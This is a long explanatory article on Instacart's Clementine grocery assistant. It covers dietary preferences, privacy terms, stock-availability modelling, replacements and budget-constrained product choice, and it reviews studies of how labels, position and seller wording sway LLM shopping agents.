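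Instacart's help page says that adjusting dietary preferences lets customers "see more of what you like". That seems to mean that suitable products are ranked higher, not that others are excluded, though a customer who selects "nut-free" may expect products with nuts to be excluded. Instacart doesn't guarantee its dietary information, and its current terms make customers responsible for how they use AI outputs, according to ConductAtlas' *AI Output Accuracy Disclaimer* (2026).

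### Rules and habits

A customer's profile may contain both "no nuts" and "usually buys vegetarian", which need different treatment. "No nuts" is an instruction that applies to every product, including those the household has never bought, until the customer withdraws it. "Usually buys vegetarian" is an estimate from behaviour and has exceptions.

When a customer who bought no meat in 38 of their last 40 orders asks for a roast chicken dinner for visitors, the request should override the habit. If the same customer has set "nut-free" and asks for brownies, the assistant should leave out walnuts even if most recipes include them.

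A mistake about an allergy is also far more serious than showing a customer too many lentil recipes, since the customer can simply ask for something else. If eating a product that contains nuts would be 10,000 times worse than going without a safe one, the software should exclude any product whose chance of containing nuts exceeds about one in 10,000. Past orders can't show with nearly that much certainty whether a customer has an allergy. Someone without an allergy may place fifty orders without nuts, and someone with one may buy walnuts for a neighbour.

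The safest design uses ordinary code to filter out products that break the customer's stated rules, and uses past orders only to rank the rest. Rules and habits can still conflict. Suppose a customer who has bought peanut butter every two weeks for years sets "nut-free" and then asks for their usual items. The household may have just learned of an allergy, or a guest with one may be staying for a week. The assistant should leave out the peanut butter and tell the customer, who can then add it back.

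It isn't clear how well Instacart separates customers' rules from their habits. In Adams's example, the assistant offers vegetarian dinners because "that's how you cook", without the customer having to say so again. The word "again" suggests that the customer had stated the preference before. But the system Adams described also learns from orders, so the assistant might equally have inferred the preference from repeated purchases of tofu and beans.

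### When history misleads

New customers have no order history, so an assistant can start with popular items or ask for a few preferences. The problem is milder for people who have a history but do much of their shopping in person. The past orders Clementine uses are Instacart orders, so someone who buys milk at a store on the way home may look like someone who hardly drinks it.

If two flatmates share an account and one is vegan while the other eats meat, their combined order history looks like that of one person who eats a bit of everything. An assistant planning dinner from it could suggest beef to the vegan. Instacart offers Family Accounts for linking several people, but it hasn't said whether Clementine distinguishes between their tastes. A customer can get around this by saying who is eating ("dinner for me, I'm the vegan"), but has to repeat it each time.

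Past orders are also slow to reflect a new diet. If someone bought cheese in every weekly order for a year and then became vegan, it would take another year for the share of their orders containing cheese to fall to half. If only the last ten orders counted, the share would fall below half after six orders. Selecting "vegan" in the preference centre should take effect immediately, which may be the centre's most useful function for existing customers.

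The assistant can reinforce the habits it measures, and this is the hardest failure to notice. It proposes the usual coffee, the customer accepts because that's the least effort, and the software records the acceptance as further evidence of a preference. Accepting a default is weaker evidence than typing the product's name, though Adams presents acceptances and rejections as a feedback loop that improves the assistant. A customer who is trying to cut down on biscuits will find them in "my usuals" every week. Replacements could add to the problem. If the store ran out of oat milk and the shopper supplied soya, the history might show a preference for soya, unless the software separates what the customer ordered from what arrived.

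Developers can reduce this effect by giving less weight to purchases the assistant suggested and by occasionally offering an alternative. Instacart hasn't said whether it does either. Measuring how accurately the assistant predicts past baskets wouldn't reveal the problem, because a system that keeps people buying the same things also makes their next basket easier to predict.

### What Instacart can do with the data

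Instacart's *Privacy Policy* (2026) dates from 15 January, before the company named its assistant Clementine. ConductAtlas, an independent service that archives companies' terms, had recorded no changes to the policy as of its last capture on 21 October. Under the policy, Instacart collects information about what customers buy, what they put in the cart and how they interact with its chatbots. It may also record clicks and keystrokes so that developers can replay a session. It can use this information to personalise the service, target advertising, and test and improve features. According to the assistant's older help page, Instacart may also use conversations to improve its AI features.

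Instacart's privacy policy lists no third parties that receive chat transcripts or customers' uploads for targeted advertising. But the categories of data that Instacart may share with advertising partners include purchase history, preference profiles, interactions with chatbots and inferences about the customer. Instacart could therefore share the inference that a customer is vegetarian without sharing the message "I've gone vegetarian."

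Medical information gets the same protection as chat transcripts, but the policy doesn't specify whether a nut-free setting is medical information or an ordinary preference, and people avoid nuts for both medical and non-medical reasons. Its strictest rules on health information apply to prescription deliveries and generally require written consent before disclosure. They don't cover a customer who mentions diabetes while planning dinner. Washington state residents have broader rights. Under Instacart's *Health Information Notice for Washington Residents*, even buying certain over-the-counter medicines can create health data, which residents can ask to see or delete.

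The assistant's help page tells customers never to share sensitive or protected health information, although the product invites them to describe their diets. Customers can ask for gluten-free food without mentioning coeliac disease. Parents face a similar conflict, because the privacy policy forbids customers to provide personal information about anyone under 18, while Instacart advertises Clementine with a request for kids' lunches. The policy defines personal information as information that can reasonably identify someone, so "Two children, no nuts" is probably fine, but giving a child's name and diagnosis would not be.

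Instacart's terms of service, as archived in April 2026, gave the company a perpetual, transferable licence to train its algorithms on content that users uploaded, according to ConductAtlas' *Perpetual AI Training License on User-Uploaded Content*. Instacart rewrote the terms in May, so the clause may not describe its current rights.

Customers can change their dietary preferences at any time. Instacart may ask them to share their contact and order details with a retailer for marketing, and customers who agree can withdraw later in their account settings. Depending on where they live, they can also request a copy of their data, have it corrected or deleted, and opt out of its sale or use for targeted advertising. A browser setting called Global Privacy Control can send that opt-out automatically. Opting out doesn't stop Instacart from using the same orders for its own recommendations.

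The policy mentions no separate switch for personalisation based on order history, and the assistant's help page mentions no button for deleting a single chat. A customer who wants Clementine to disregard one bad month of orders may only be able to make the general deletion request. DoorDash offers a more convenient option for its own assistant. Customers can tell it in the chat to forget something, according to DoorDash's *Meet Your New AI Assistant*.

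Instacart sets no fixed period for keeping chats or orders. It says it keeps personal information for as long as its purposes require, considering how sensitive the data is. Its policy also allows it to transfer customers' information to a company that acquires Instacart, before or after the sale, so DoorDash could receive the order histories that Clementine uses.

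## Estimating what is on the store's shelves

A list drawn from past orders can match what a household wants and still include items that the store has run out of. Instacart has promised suggestions that reflect the shelves "in real time", yet one of its engineering posts on replacements, which Machine Learning Times republished, describes the difficulty of predicting availability "without real-time inventory data". The two statements are consistent if "real time" means that Instacart keeps updating an estimate, since nobody counts the stock when a customer types a message.

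### Why store records are wrong

A retailer's stock record is usually a running total of deliveries minus sales. Theft makes the total too high because no sale is recorded. The total also includes a jar left in the wrong aisle, where nobody can find it. If a cashier scans one strawberry yoghurt four times instead of four different flavours once each, four records are wrong. A carton in another customer's trolley counts as stock until that customer pays.

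In *Introducing Store View and Second Store Check*, Danker cites a study by the ECR Retail Loss Group that found as much as 60% of inventory records are inaccurate. That figure includes errors that are harmless to customers, such as a record of 12 jars when 11 are on the shelf. The errors that cause trouble are records that show two or three jars when the shelf is empty.

A delay between payment and picking makes this worse. Corsten, Laporte and Jagabathula point out in *Improving Substitutions in Online Ordering* that a customer may pay hours before anyone starts picking the order, and that an item marked "in stock" may have sold by then. Instacart explained in a July 2023 post on item availability that items aren't reserved until the shopper picks them up.

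Shoppers also miss items that are in the store. An early Instacart post, which Best Practice AI quotes, gives the example of crisps that a store has moved next to the salsa. Instacart therefore tries to predict whether a shopper will find the item, which is more useful to the customer than predicting whether the store has it.

### Ten million signals a day

Retailers send Instacart stock data, which arrived about once a day according to an older Instacart post. Shoppers also provide evidence of what is in stock whenever they scan an item into an order or mark it as not found. A replacement shows that one product was missing and another was there. Video of the shelves is a newer source.

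At Clementine's launch, Instacart put the total at more than 10 million signals a day, from nearly 100,000 stores and a catalogue of more than 2 billion items. The catalogue figure almost certainly counts products store by store, because Danker had put the number of unique items at 17 million, and Instacart's availability system treats the same product in two stores as two items. That averages about 20,000 items per store, which is plausible for a mixture of supermarkets and smaller shops.

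Ten million signals a day across 100,000 stores averages 100 per store. Across 2 billion items, it averages one signal per item every 200 days, so even if every signal concerned a different item, a day's signals would cover only 0.5% of the catalogue.

Most of these signals are probably a by-product of ordinary picking. Danker gave the same figure of 10 million a day in early 2025, and Instacart (2025) reported 83.2 million orders for the first quarter of that year, or about 925,000 a day. That is about 11 signals per order, and a typical order had over a dozen items. So the signals accumulate where people already buy, and popular products get them far more often than the average of once in 200 days.

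Instacart's shoppers visit a large store more than 15 times a day on average. If a third of those visits include bananas, Instacart gets about five reports on bananas every day. If one visit in a thousand includes capers, it gets a report about every 67 days and has to infer whether they are in stock the rest of the time. These gaps matter for an assistant that suggests recipes, because a new recipe may need an item that no shopper has looked for in months. A request to "order my usuals" is less affected, because it will mostly produce products that other customers also buy often.

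### From signals to a probability

Instacart described its method in another engineering post from July 2023. The company may have changed the method since, but the post is the most detailed account of the kind of model that Clementine probably depends on. The model uses three components to estimate the probability that a shopper will find each item.

The first, general availability, is how often shoppers normally find the item. The software starts with the most local and recent reports and widens the search until it has enough. For organic bananas, it needs only one store's reports from the past seven days. For a rarely bought product, it may have to go back 180 days and pool reports from stores across the country. It can also use reports on similar products. This gives every item a starting estimate, though a national average is a poor guide to a store that has stopped selling the item.

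The second component, trending, measures recent departures from that baseline, such as a run on paper towels before a storm. It uses XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, and covers observations from the past half day to 30 days.

When a shopper reports an item missing, the third component uses past restocking times to estimate how soon it will return. Suppose a shopper finds no oat milk at 6 pm. In the past, this store has restocked it within two hours 20% of the time and by 10 the next morning 80% of the time. The chance of finding oat milk is then roughly 20% for an order picked at 8 pm and 80% for one picked at 10 the next morning.

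Instacart's previous system used a single score for both current availability and availability at delivery. A customer ordering at night for the next day could see an item as out of stock and be unable to buy it, even though the store would restock before the shopper arrived. The 2023 design can supply one score for current availability, used to decide which store to send a shopper to, and another for availability at delivery, used when a customer fills a cart. Clementine needs the delivery score when someone plans Monday's lunches on Saturday night.

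How often Instacart recalculates a score depends on how recently it has had news of the item:

| Latest signal | Share of items scored | Recalculation in the 2023 design |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 hours | About 1% | Trending hourly, plus the real-time component |
| Within a month | About 85% | Daily |
| Older | The remaining 14% or so | Daily |

Instacart wrote in the same post that most of its catalogue had few or no shopper signals, so shoppers' reports alone could hardly cover 85% of items in a month. Retailers' stock data presumably counts as a signal here too.

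As the catalogue has grown, Instacart has recalculated most items' scores less often. It once recalculated scores for 200 million items every 30 minutes, and later for 500 million every hour. The 2023 design updated about 99% of items only once a day and cut computing costs by about 80%. Customers probably lost little, because recalculating an item's score every half hour adds almost no information if nobody has reported on the item since the day before.

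In *Instacart’s Item Availability Architecture*, Prescott describes two ways updated scores reach the app. Software copies them into the app's database several times a day. It also requests a newer score when an item appears in search results and its stored score is too old. This update runs in the background, so the search that triggers it may still use the old score. A customer who asks Clementine for a recipe could therefore get a suggestion based on that morning's score, shortly before a newer one arrives.

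### Deciding what to show

Instacart hides items whose estimated probability of being in stock is below a threshold. It describes this as a trade-off between selection and found rate, the share of requested items that shoppers find. If Instacart offers 100 items that each have a 0.7 probability of being in stock, shoppers will find about 70 of them. If it hides all 100, customers can't order the roughly 70 that are on the shelf.

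The threshold can vary by retailer, region, product category and group of customers, so two customers may see different selections from the same shelf. Prescott gives an example in which three models, three categories, four retailers, two regions and eight customer groups would require 576 separate thresholds. Instacart avoids this by giving each model a base threshold and adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each segment, which in this example takes 20 numbers. During a shortage of baby formula, its staff could change only the setting for formula.

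Instacart's choice of thresholds is partly commercial. It says availability affects advertising revenue, customer orders and shoppers' efficiency, among other things, and that it can trade these off by moving the thresholds. It has a strong reason not to set them too low. In its research, customers whose orders had a perfect found rate were twice as likely to return as those with a low one, and the effect was larger for new customers.

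For items in between, the app can show the uncertainty. Instacart added "low stock" and "many in stock" badges, and a "Request" button for items that were running out. Fewer baskets then contained items with low availability, and orders went up. An assistant could easily leave this information out. If Clementine searches the same filtered catalogue, its language model never receives the hidden products, so it may tell a customer that the store has no capers when Instacart only doubts that it has them. If Clementine confidently says that a product just above the threshold is in stock, the customer gets less warning than a badge would give.

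Instacart has published little about how accurate the scores are. Fortune reported in June 2020 that the availability model was correct about 85% of the time, which was worse than before the pandemic. Prescott wrote in 2023 that order quality had returned to its earlier level. A percentage of correct predictions is hard to interpret, because if shoppers find 95% of the items people order, a program that always predicts "in stock" will be right 95% of the time without identifying any missing items. It would be more useful to know whether shoppers find nine out of ten items that score 0.9. Instacart monitors the average difference between scores and found rates and can use it to correct the thresholds, but doesn't publish it.

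### Filming the shelves

More signals would help most with products that shoppers rarely pick, and a camera can record these even when nobody has ordered them. Through Store View, introduced in 2025, Instacart pays shoppers to film store aisles and uses computer vision to identify which products are on the shelves and which have run out. On 16 July 2026, eight weeks before Clementine's launch, Instacart (2026) announced that it had bought Arpalus, a company founded in 2019 that specialises in this technology. Instacart didn't disclose the price, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Instacart Acquires Arpalus Shelf-Scanning Technology* (2026).

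A shopper records a short video of the shelf with a phone. If the angle or distance is wrong, the app prompts the shopper to adjust it. The software then identifies the individual products, and Instacart says it works even with bad lighting, weak Wi-Fi and thousands of similar packages close together. The same software can run on cameras attached to Caper Carts, Instacart's smart shopping carts, which would film the shelves as customers shop.

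Instacart says the software identifies items on the shelf with an average accuracy of "more than 95%". An average can include easy products, such as large cereal boxes, and much harder ones, such as small jars of spices. The figure also measures how well the software recognises products that are there, while an online customer needs to know which ones are missing. If an aisle had 1,000 products, 50 of them out of stock, and the software were 95% accurate at both tasks, it would detect about 48 of the 50 gaps. But it would also report about 48 of the 950 available products as missing, so half of its out-of-stock reports would be wrong. Instacart could reduce these false alarms by combining the video with recent sales and shoppers' reports.

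Even a perfect scan starts to go out of date once the camera moves on, so a product that sells out twice a day needs several scans a day. In an early trial, one shopper in Pennsylvania earned $12 for about 10 minutes of filming a display of Dove body care products, according to RetailWire, which cited Business Insider. At that rate, filming 50 displays once a day would cost $600 per store. Filming during ordinary orders should cost less, and cart cameras should cost even less, but only some stores have the carts. Danker expected the carts to update some stores' inventory as often as every hour. Instacart was still piloting Store View with retailers including McKeevers and Sprouts when it bought Arpalus, so shelf video has so far probably contributed little to most of the carts Clementine builds.

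### Thirty items at once

Even when the found rate for each item is high, the chance of finding everything in a cart can be low. If shoppers find each item independently with probability *p*, the chance of finding all *n* items is *pⁿ*.

| Found rate per item | All 12 items found | All 30 items found |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 42% | 11% |
| 95% | 54% | 21% |
| 97% | 69% | 40% |
| 99% | 89% | 74% |

These rates are illustrative, though 93% matches Instacart's estimate that people shopping for themselves replace 7% of the items they are looking for. At 97%, a cart of 30 items has 0.9 missing on average, and most carts that size are missing at least one. Raising the rate to 99% nearly doubles the number of complete orders. Instacart says orders placed with Clementine contain more items than usual, so they should have missing items more often at the same found rate.

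In reality the items aren't independent. A late lorry can empty the whole bread aisle, and an inexperienced shopper may miss several things in one order. Suppose the found rate is 99% on nine days out of ten and 79% on the tenth. The average is still 97%, but about 67% of 30-item orders are complete instead of 40%, because the missing items are concentrated in fewer orders. Customers on the bad day lack about six items each. The average found rate therefore doesn't show whether many customers went without a minor item or a few went without the main ingredients for a meal.

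An assistant's choice of meals can make such clusters more or less likely. A week of sandwiches depends on one bread delivery, so mixing in pasta and wraps reduces the risk. The assistant should also give the most weight to the stock of essential ingredients, since a chicken curry can be made without coriander but not without chicken. Instacart's published designs score each item separately and don't describe a score for a whole recipe.

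### When the shopper can't find it

Instacart tries to arrange a replacement before the shopper reaches the shelf. In the older design, the app asks customers to choose a replacement while they browse if an item has a low availability score. About half of customers leave the choice to the shopper, who gets a few suggestions from the replacement model.

That model gave more weight to what customers had accepted before than to product names and departments. In Instacart's example, matching Meyer lemons by name could bring up Mrs. Meyer's lemon soap, while the replacement history shows that customers usually choose Meyer lemon juice, which is in a different part of the store. A later version has two models, according to Snacks Weekly on Data Science's *Out-of-Stock Product Recommendations with Machine Learning [Instacart]* (2025). A deep learning model learns general relationships between products,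 which helps with products that have little replacement history, and an engagement model learns from customers' behaviour.

The right replacement still depends on why the customer wanted the product. Lemon juice can replace a lemon for flavouring salmon, but not as a garnish. In an ordinary order, neither the shopper nor the replacement model has that information unless the customer adds a note. Clementine may have it, because the customer asked for a particular recipe. Passing the purpose on to the replacement model would be an advantage of ordering by conversation, but Instacart hasn't said that Clementine does this.

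Instacart has said several times that its replacements take account of diet. It told shareholders in 2023 that it considered price, dietary preferences and favourite brands when suggesting replacements. In a 2025 letter, it described a new personalised model that used dietary needs and past preferences. In Instacart's *Q2 2026 Maplebear Inc Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Chris Rogers said another new model "better incorporates" dietary preferences and was "much more likely" to recommend a relevant replacement, such as a gluten-free or allergen-free one. The model may still recommend an unsuitable item, so customers with allergies need to check each replacement.

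Customers can choose a specific replacement in advance, pick one on the order-tracking page while the shopper is working, or leave the decision to the shopper. Most delivery services also let customers refuse a replacement and go without the missing item, according to the consumer group Checkbook. Refusing is often better when the items are for a recipe. If the shopper can't get chicken, the customer may also want to drop the coconut milk and lemongrass, but a system that replaces items one at a time won't suggest that. The shopper may be halfway round the store when the chicken turns out to be unavailable, so the customer has to watch the phone to make those changes in time.

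In 2025, Instacart also began piloting Second Store Check, which lets it ask a second shopper to look for an item at another nearby branch of the same retailer when the first shopper can't find it. Danker said this often takes minutes, because shoppers already at the store or within a mile of it accept more than half of all orders.

### Found rates and outside tests

Instacart says its found rate leads the industry but doesn't publish it. Rogers said in the 2026 call that both the found rate and the "perfect order fill rate" had improved year over year for the 16th quarter in a row. The perfect order fill rate is the share of orders in which the shopper either found every item or replaced it successfully. It rose by more than 11 percentage points between 2022 and the second quarter of 2024, according to Instacart (2024), and by 15 points in the three years to early 2025. Instacart (2026)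 reported a 5-point rise over the year to the end of 2025.

Without the starting rate, we can infer only that a rate that rose by 15 points was at most 85% before the increase. Large gains for whole orders can also come from small gains per item. For a 12-item order whose items are filled independently, raising the chance of filling the whole order from 70% to 85% requires raising the per-item fill rate only from about 97.1% to 98.7%.

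Figures from the third quarter of 2023 give a rough idea of the found rate. Instacart "successfully recommended" more than 75 million replacements across 66.2 million orders that quarter, or about 1.1 per order. If an order had 12 to 15 items and each recommendation led to an actual replacement, shoppers replaced 8% to 9% of items. The found rate would then have been a little over 90%, before subtracting refunded items. The true rate was higher if the 75 million include replacements that customers approved in advance but never needed. The found rate has improved since.

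According to Instacart, about 95% of customers were satisfied with their replacements. At 1.1 replacements per order, that leaves about one unsatisfactory replacement in every 18 orders.

The available outside tests cover other services. Intouch Insight (2025), a mystery-shopping company, placed 600 orders in the United States through Uber Eats, DoorDash, Grubhub and brands' own apps between April and June 2025. More than one in ten contained something the customer considered inaccurate. Those orders came from convenience stores and fast-food restaurants, so most were probably much smaller than a weekly grocery order, which has many more chances to go wrong.

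The British consumer group Which? surveyed online grocery shoppers and found that substitutions had affected 20% of them, down from 29% a year earlier. Results varied widely between supermarkets. About 30% of Tesco's customers had out-of-stock items in their latest order, and 16% of Iceland's reported missing items. These are percentages of customers, so they can't be compared directly with a found rate, which is a percentage of items.

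## Choosing products and quantities within a budget

Once Clementine has a list and an estimate of what the store has in stock, it has to pick a product for each line and decide how many packs to buy. "Almond milk" may match a dozen cartons that differ in size, flavour, sugar and price.

Instacart hasn't explained how Clementine chooses products and quantities, but any assistant of this kind has to do roughly the same things. Suppose a savoury sauce needs 16 fluid ounces of unsweetened almond milk, and a product search returns a 64-ounce carton of original, a 64-ounce carton of unsweetened vanilla and a 32-ounce carton of plain unsweetened. The software checks each product's attributes and rejects the original because it contains sugar. It ranks the plain carton first because vanilla would spoil the sauce, and it needs only one carton to cover the 16 ounces.

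### Getting facts off the packaging

This works only if the catalogue records size, flavour and sugar content separately. As Lin explains in *Scaling Catalog Attribute Extraction with Multi-modal LLMs*, which Instacart published in August 2025, engineers used to fill in these attributes with simple text rules or a separate machine-learning model for each one. A rule can find the word "organic", but it is less reliable for an orange-flavoured product whose description also mentions the grape and strawberry versions. Neither method could read photos, so both missed anything that appeared only on the packaging.

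Instacart's newer system, PARSE (Product Attribute Recognition System for E-commerce), sends a language model the product's text and images with a definition of the attribute to extract. It then prompts the model to answer whether the extracted value is correct. PARSE uses the probability the model assigns to "yes" as a confidence score, and people review the values with low scores. A wrong value can still get a high score, so Instacart also has people or another model check samples of new products. Walmart also separates extraction from quality checking.

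Some attributes require arithmetic. In one of Lin's examples, a pack is described as three boxes of 124 tissues, and the model has to multiply to get 372. If the catalogue recorded only 124, a $5.58 pack would seem to cost 4.5 cents per tissue instead of 1.5, and an assistant looking for the cheapest option would pass over it. For sheet counts, language models that read only text did much better than the old rules. Adding images raised recall, the share of correct values that the system finds, by a further 10%.

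Some attributes are much harder than others. The first prompt for "organic" was 95% accurate and took a day, compared with a week under the old methods. "Low sugar" has a more complicated definition and took three days. A cheaper model did about as well on simple attributes at 70% lower cost, but its accuracy fell by 60% on difficult ones. Customers who need low-sugar food therefore depend more on Instacart's choice of model than customers who want organic food do.

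Lin wrote before Clementine existed, but these attributes support Smart Shop, and Clementine uses Smart Shop's preferences. In the second quarter of 2026, Instacart also began testing personalised health tags and nutrition scores meant to make products easier to compare.

### The choice as an optimisation problem

With these facts, a programmer can state the task precisely: find the products that best fit the list without exceeding the customer's limit.

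| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *i* | A line on the list | Burgers |
| *j* | A product in the store | A pack of fresh patties |
| *q*ᵢ | Amount needed | 10 patties |
| *s*ⱼ | Amount in one pack | 4 patties |
| *n*ᵢⱼ | Whole packs needed | 3 |
| *p*ⱼ | Price of one pack | $8.99 |
| *f*ᵢⱼ | How well the product fits the line, from 0 to 10 | 9 |
| *d*ⱼ | 1 if the product obeys the customer's dietary rules, otherwise 0 | 1 |
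| *a*ⱼ | Estimated probability that the shopper finds it | 0.96 |
| *t* | Lowest acceptable probability | 0.90 |
| *B* | Spending limit | $100 |
| *y*ᵢⱼ | 1 if the assistant picks product *j* for line *i*, otherwise 0 | 1 |

The software chooses the values of *y*ᵢⱼ that maximise the total fit:

Σᵢ Σⱼ *f*ᵢⱼ *y*ᵢⱼ

The choice has to meet these conditions:

- Σⱼ *y*ᵢⱼ = 1 for every *i*, so each line gets exactly one product.
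- Σᵢ Σⱼ *n*ᵢⱼ *p*ⱼ *y*ᵢⱼ ≤ *B*, so the total stays within the limit.
- *y*ᵢⱼ = 0 if *d*ⱼ = 0 or *a*ⱼ < *t*, which rules out products that break the diet or are probably missing.
- *n*ᵢⱼ = ⌈*q*ᵢ / *s*ⱼ⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

Mathematicians call choosing one product for each line of a shopping list within a budget a multiple-choice knapsack problem. Ten lines with ten candidates each allow 10 billion possible carts, but a program can avoid trying them all by going through the list one line at a time and keeping only the best cart found for each total in cents. With a $100 limit, that takes about a million steps, which a computer can do in well under a second, so a language model doesn't need to do this arithmetic.

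The fit score is the hard part because it has to combine the recipe, the household's habits and the customer's taste in one number. A language model may well supply it. Adding the scores treats the lines in the cart as independent, but some depend on each other, as burger buns do on burgers.

In this version of the problem, spending less than the limit doesn't improve a cart's score, so a $99.90 cart beats a $75 one if its fit is even slightly better. To reward savings, the programmer can subtract λ times the total cost from the total fit, where λ is the amount of fit the customer would give up to save a dollar. A request for "budget-friendly" lunches doesn't specify *B*, so the assistant has to guess λ. Instacart has a financial reason to keep that guess low because it benefits from larger carts.

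### A barbecue for 10 people under $100

Adams's June example is a good test because it has a clear limit. Suppose each guest eats a burger and a bratwurst and drinks two cans of soda. The prices here are made up but fairly ordinary.

| Item | Needed | Pack and price | Packs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh burger patties | 10 | 4 for $8.99 | 3 | $26.97 |
| Burger buns | 10 | 8 for $3.49 | 2 | $6.98 |
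| Bratwurst | 10 | 5 for $6.49 | 2 | $12.98 |
| Hot dog buns | 10 | 8 for $3.49 | 2 | $6.98 |
| Cheese slices | 10 | 12 for $4.99 | 1 | $4.99 |
| Corn on the cob | 10 | 1 for $0.75 | 10 | $7.50 |
| Coleslaw | 2.5 lb | 1 lb for $4.49 | 3 | $13.47 |
| Watermelon | 1 | 1 for $6.99 | 1 | $6.99 |
| Soda | 20 cans | 12 for $8.49 | 2 | $16.98 |
| Ketchup | 1 bottle | 1 for $3.29 | 1 | $3.29 |
| **Total** | | | | **$107.13** |

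If stores sold exact amounts at the same unit prices, this food would cost $91.49. Rounding up to whole packs adds $15.64, or 17%, and leaves the host with 12 spare buns, two patties, four cans of soda and some cheese and coleslaw. An assistant that multiplied unit prices by the amounts needed would wrongly calculate that the barbecue cost less than $100.

The cart is $7.13 over budget. Store-brand soda at $4.99 a case would save $7.00, which leaves the total 13 cents too high. Dropping the watermelon would save $6.99 and leave it 14 cents too high. Replacing the fresh patties with a frozen box of 12 for $17.99 saves $8.98, brings the total to $98.15, and still gives everyone a burger. If frozen patties score 8 for fit and fresh ones 9, this swap lowers the fit score by one point.

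That leaves $1.85 to spare. Instacart warned on its help page that prices may be estimated, and one expensive replacement could push the order over the limit. A careful assistant would aim for a somewhat lower total, or at least tell the customer how close the cart is to $100.

The customer also has to pay more than the price of the goods. Suppose delivery costs $3.99, the service fee is 5%, the customer tips 10%, and an 8% sales tax applies only to the soda:

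| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Goods | $98.15 |
| Delivery | $3.99 |
| Service fee | $4.91 |
| Sales tax | $1.36 |
| Tip | $9.82 |
| **Customer pays** | **$118.23** |

If the customer meant $100 including fees, tax and tip, the groceries can cost only about $82. Meeting that limit would mean choosing store-brand soda, leaving out the watermelon and buying two tubs of coleslaw instead of three. Instacart hasn't said whether Clementine counts fees, tax and tip towards a spending limit. Since this changes what goes in the cart, the assistant should at least state whether its total includes them.

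According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, Instacart advertised free delivery on customers' first three orders but charged service fees that it didn't disclose until checkout. In December 2025, Instacart agreed to pay $60 million to settle the case, which also concerned customers it had enrolled in Instacart+ without their informed consent. In April 2026, the FTC asked for comments on whether food and grocery delivery platforms need a new rule on fees, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment by May 18 on Food Delivery Pricing and Fees* (2026).

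### When the customer names no brand

Most shopping lists don't specify brand or size. On 30 October 2026, Walmart published an example of its own assistant, Sparky, turning a photographed holiday list into a cart of nine items for $64.21. Sparky detected that the Glad trash bags the customer had bought before were out of stock, and it notified the customer that it had recommended options for items with no purchase history (Rijo, *Walmart's AI agent Sparky turns photos of handwritten lists into carts*, 2026).

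The most expensive item Rijo mentions is a $16.99 set of 100 Christmas paper plates and napkins, which is 26% of the bill. The other eight items average about $5.90. If a customer writes only "paper plates", the assistant chooses the brand, pattern and number of plates, and whether napkins come with them. A host with 12 guests might have been happy with 20 plain plates for a few dollars. The choice of plates could affect the total more than finding the cheapest version of everything else.

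Walmart chose this example to advertise Sparky, so it doesn't show how well the assistant usually performs. Rijo notes that Walmart hasn't disclosed whether brands can pay to be among Sparky's picks.

### What sways an agent's choice

Even without payment, a language model may favour a product for reasons the customer wouldn't care about. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store to measure this in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*. They asked three models to choose one product from a grid with two rows of four. The categories included toilet paper and toothpaste, but also products less like groceries, such as washing machines. For each category, they generated 500 versions of the page, randomly changing the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels. Because the changes were random, the researchers could measure how each one affected how often a model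 picked a product.

The table gives the estimated effect on a product that a model would otherwise choose 10% of the time. Allouah and colleagues report the first three rows, and the last row follows from their price coefficients.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
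| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price 10% higher | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |

A store's endorsement therefore mattered far more than a 10% price rise, and so did a product's position. All three models preferred the top row, and for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product up from the bottom row offset roughly a doubling of its price. Column preferences differed, with GPT-4.1 strongly favouring the first column and Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two.

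A grocery assistant usually gets search results as structured text, not a picture of a page. Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a plain ranked list and found that a product's position still strongly affected the models' choices. Telling the models to ignore position had little effect. Telling them to also prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, but some position bias remained.

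The models also sometimes failed to choose the cheapest of otherwise identical products. When the price difference was small, GPT-4.1 made this mistake about 9% of the time. Newer models generally made it less often, and larger discounts reduced the errors further.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared how AI agents and people choose between two products on a shopping site. It covered more than 80,000 trials on 17 models and 1,500 of the same choices made by 30 people. A lower price raised the chance of choosing a product by 15 to 34 percentage points for the 13 models that showed a clear preference, and by about 9 points for people, an effect too uncertain to distinguish from zero. When the two products had the same rating, price affected most models' choices much more, and Llama 4 Maverick's preference for the cheaper product reached 93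 points.

The models reacted to small price differences almost as if they were large ones. When the researchers told them that the user was on a tight budget, their behaviour changed abruptly, and price outweighed most other considerations. An assistant that behaves this way might respond to "budget-friendly kid lunches" by choosing the cheapest version of everything. If ordinary code enforced a fixed spending limit, the assistant could keep the better bread and save money on something the children won't notice.

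A newer experiment, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026), measured how large a price increase sellers' wording can offset. The researchers showed models two matched products, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. They ran 113,472 trials on seven models, using headphones and coffee machines.

When GPT-4o chose between headphones, a claim that a product was a best-seller with over 10,000 customers offset a 12.9% higher price. A recommendation from audio experts offset a 19.8% higher price, while "only a few left in stock" offset 1.6%. If the best-seller effect carried over to groceries, a $5 jar of sauce could cost about 65 cents more before the model switched to an equivalent jar. The effect varied widely between models, and the same best-seller claim offset only a 1.8% higher price for Claude Sonnet.

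Price barely affected some small models' choices. Offered two identical products, one of them 10% more expensive, GPT-4o mini chose the more expensive one 35% of the time and Amazon's Nova Micro 44%, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. If companies that use small models to save money, as Instacart does in parts of its search, let those models pick products, customers may pay more.

Product order affected choices in the experiments, but the favoured position varied. GPT-4o tended to choose the first product in Buecheler and colleagues' trials and the second in Cherep and colleagues' matched comparisons. The layout may explain the difference, because one team put both products in a single prompt and the other had the agent open them in separate tabs. Developers can't assume that every model favours the top of the list, but they could shuffle the candidates, score each one separately, and leave marketing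 claims out of the text the model sees.

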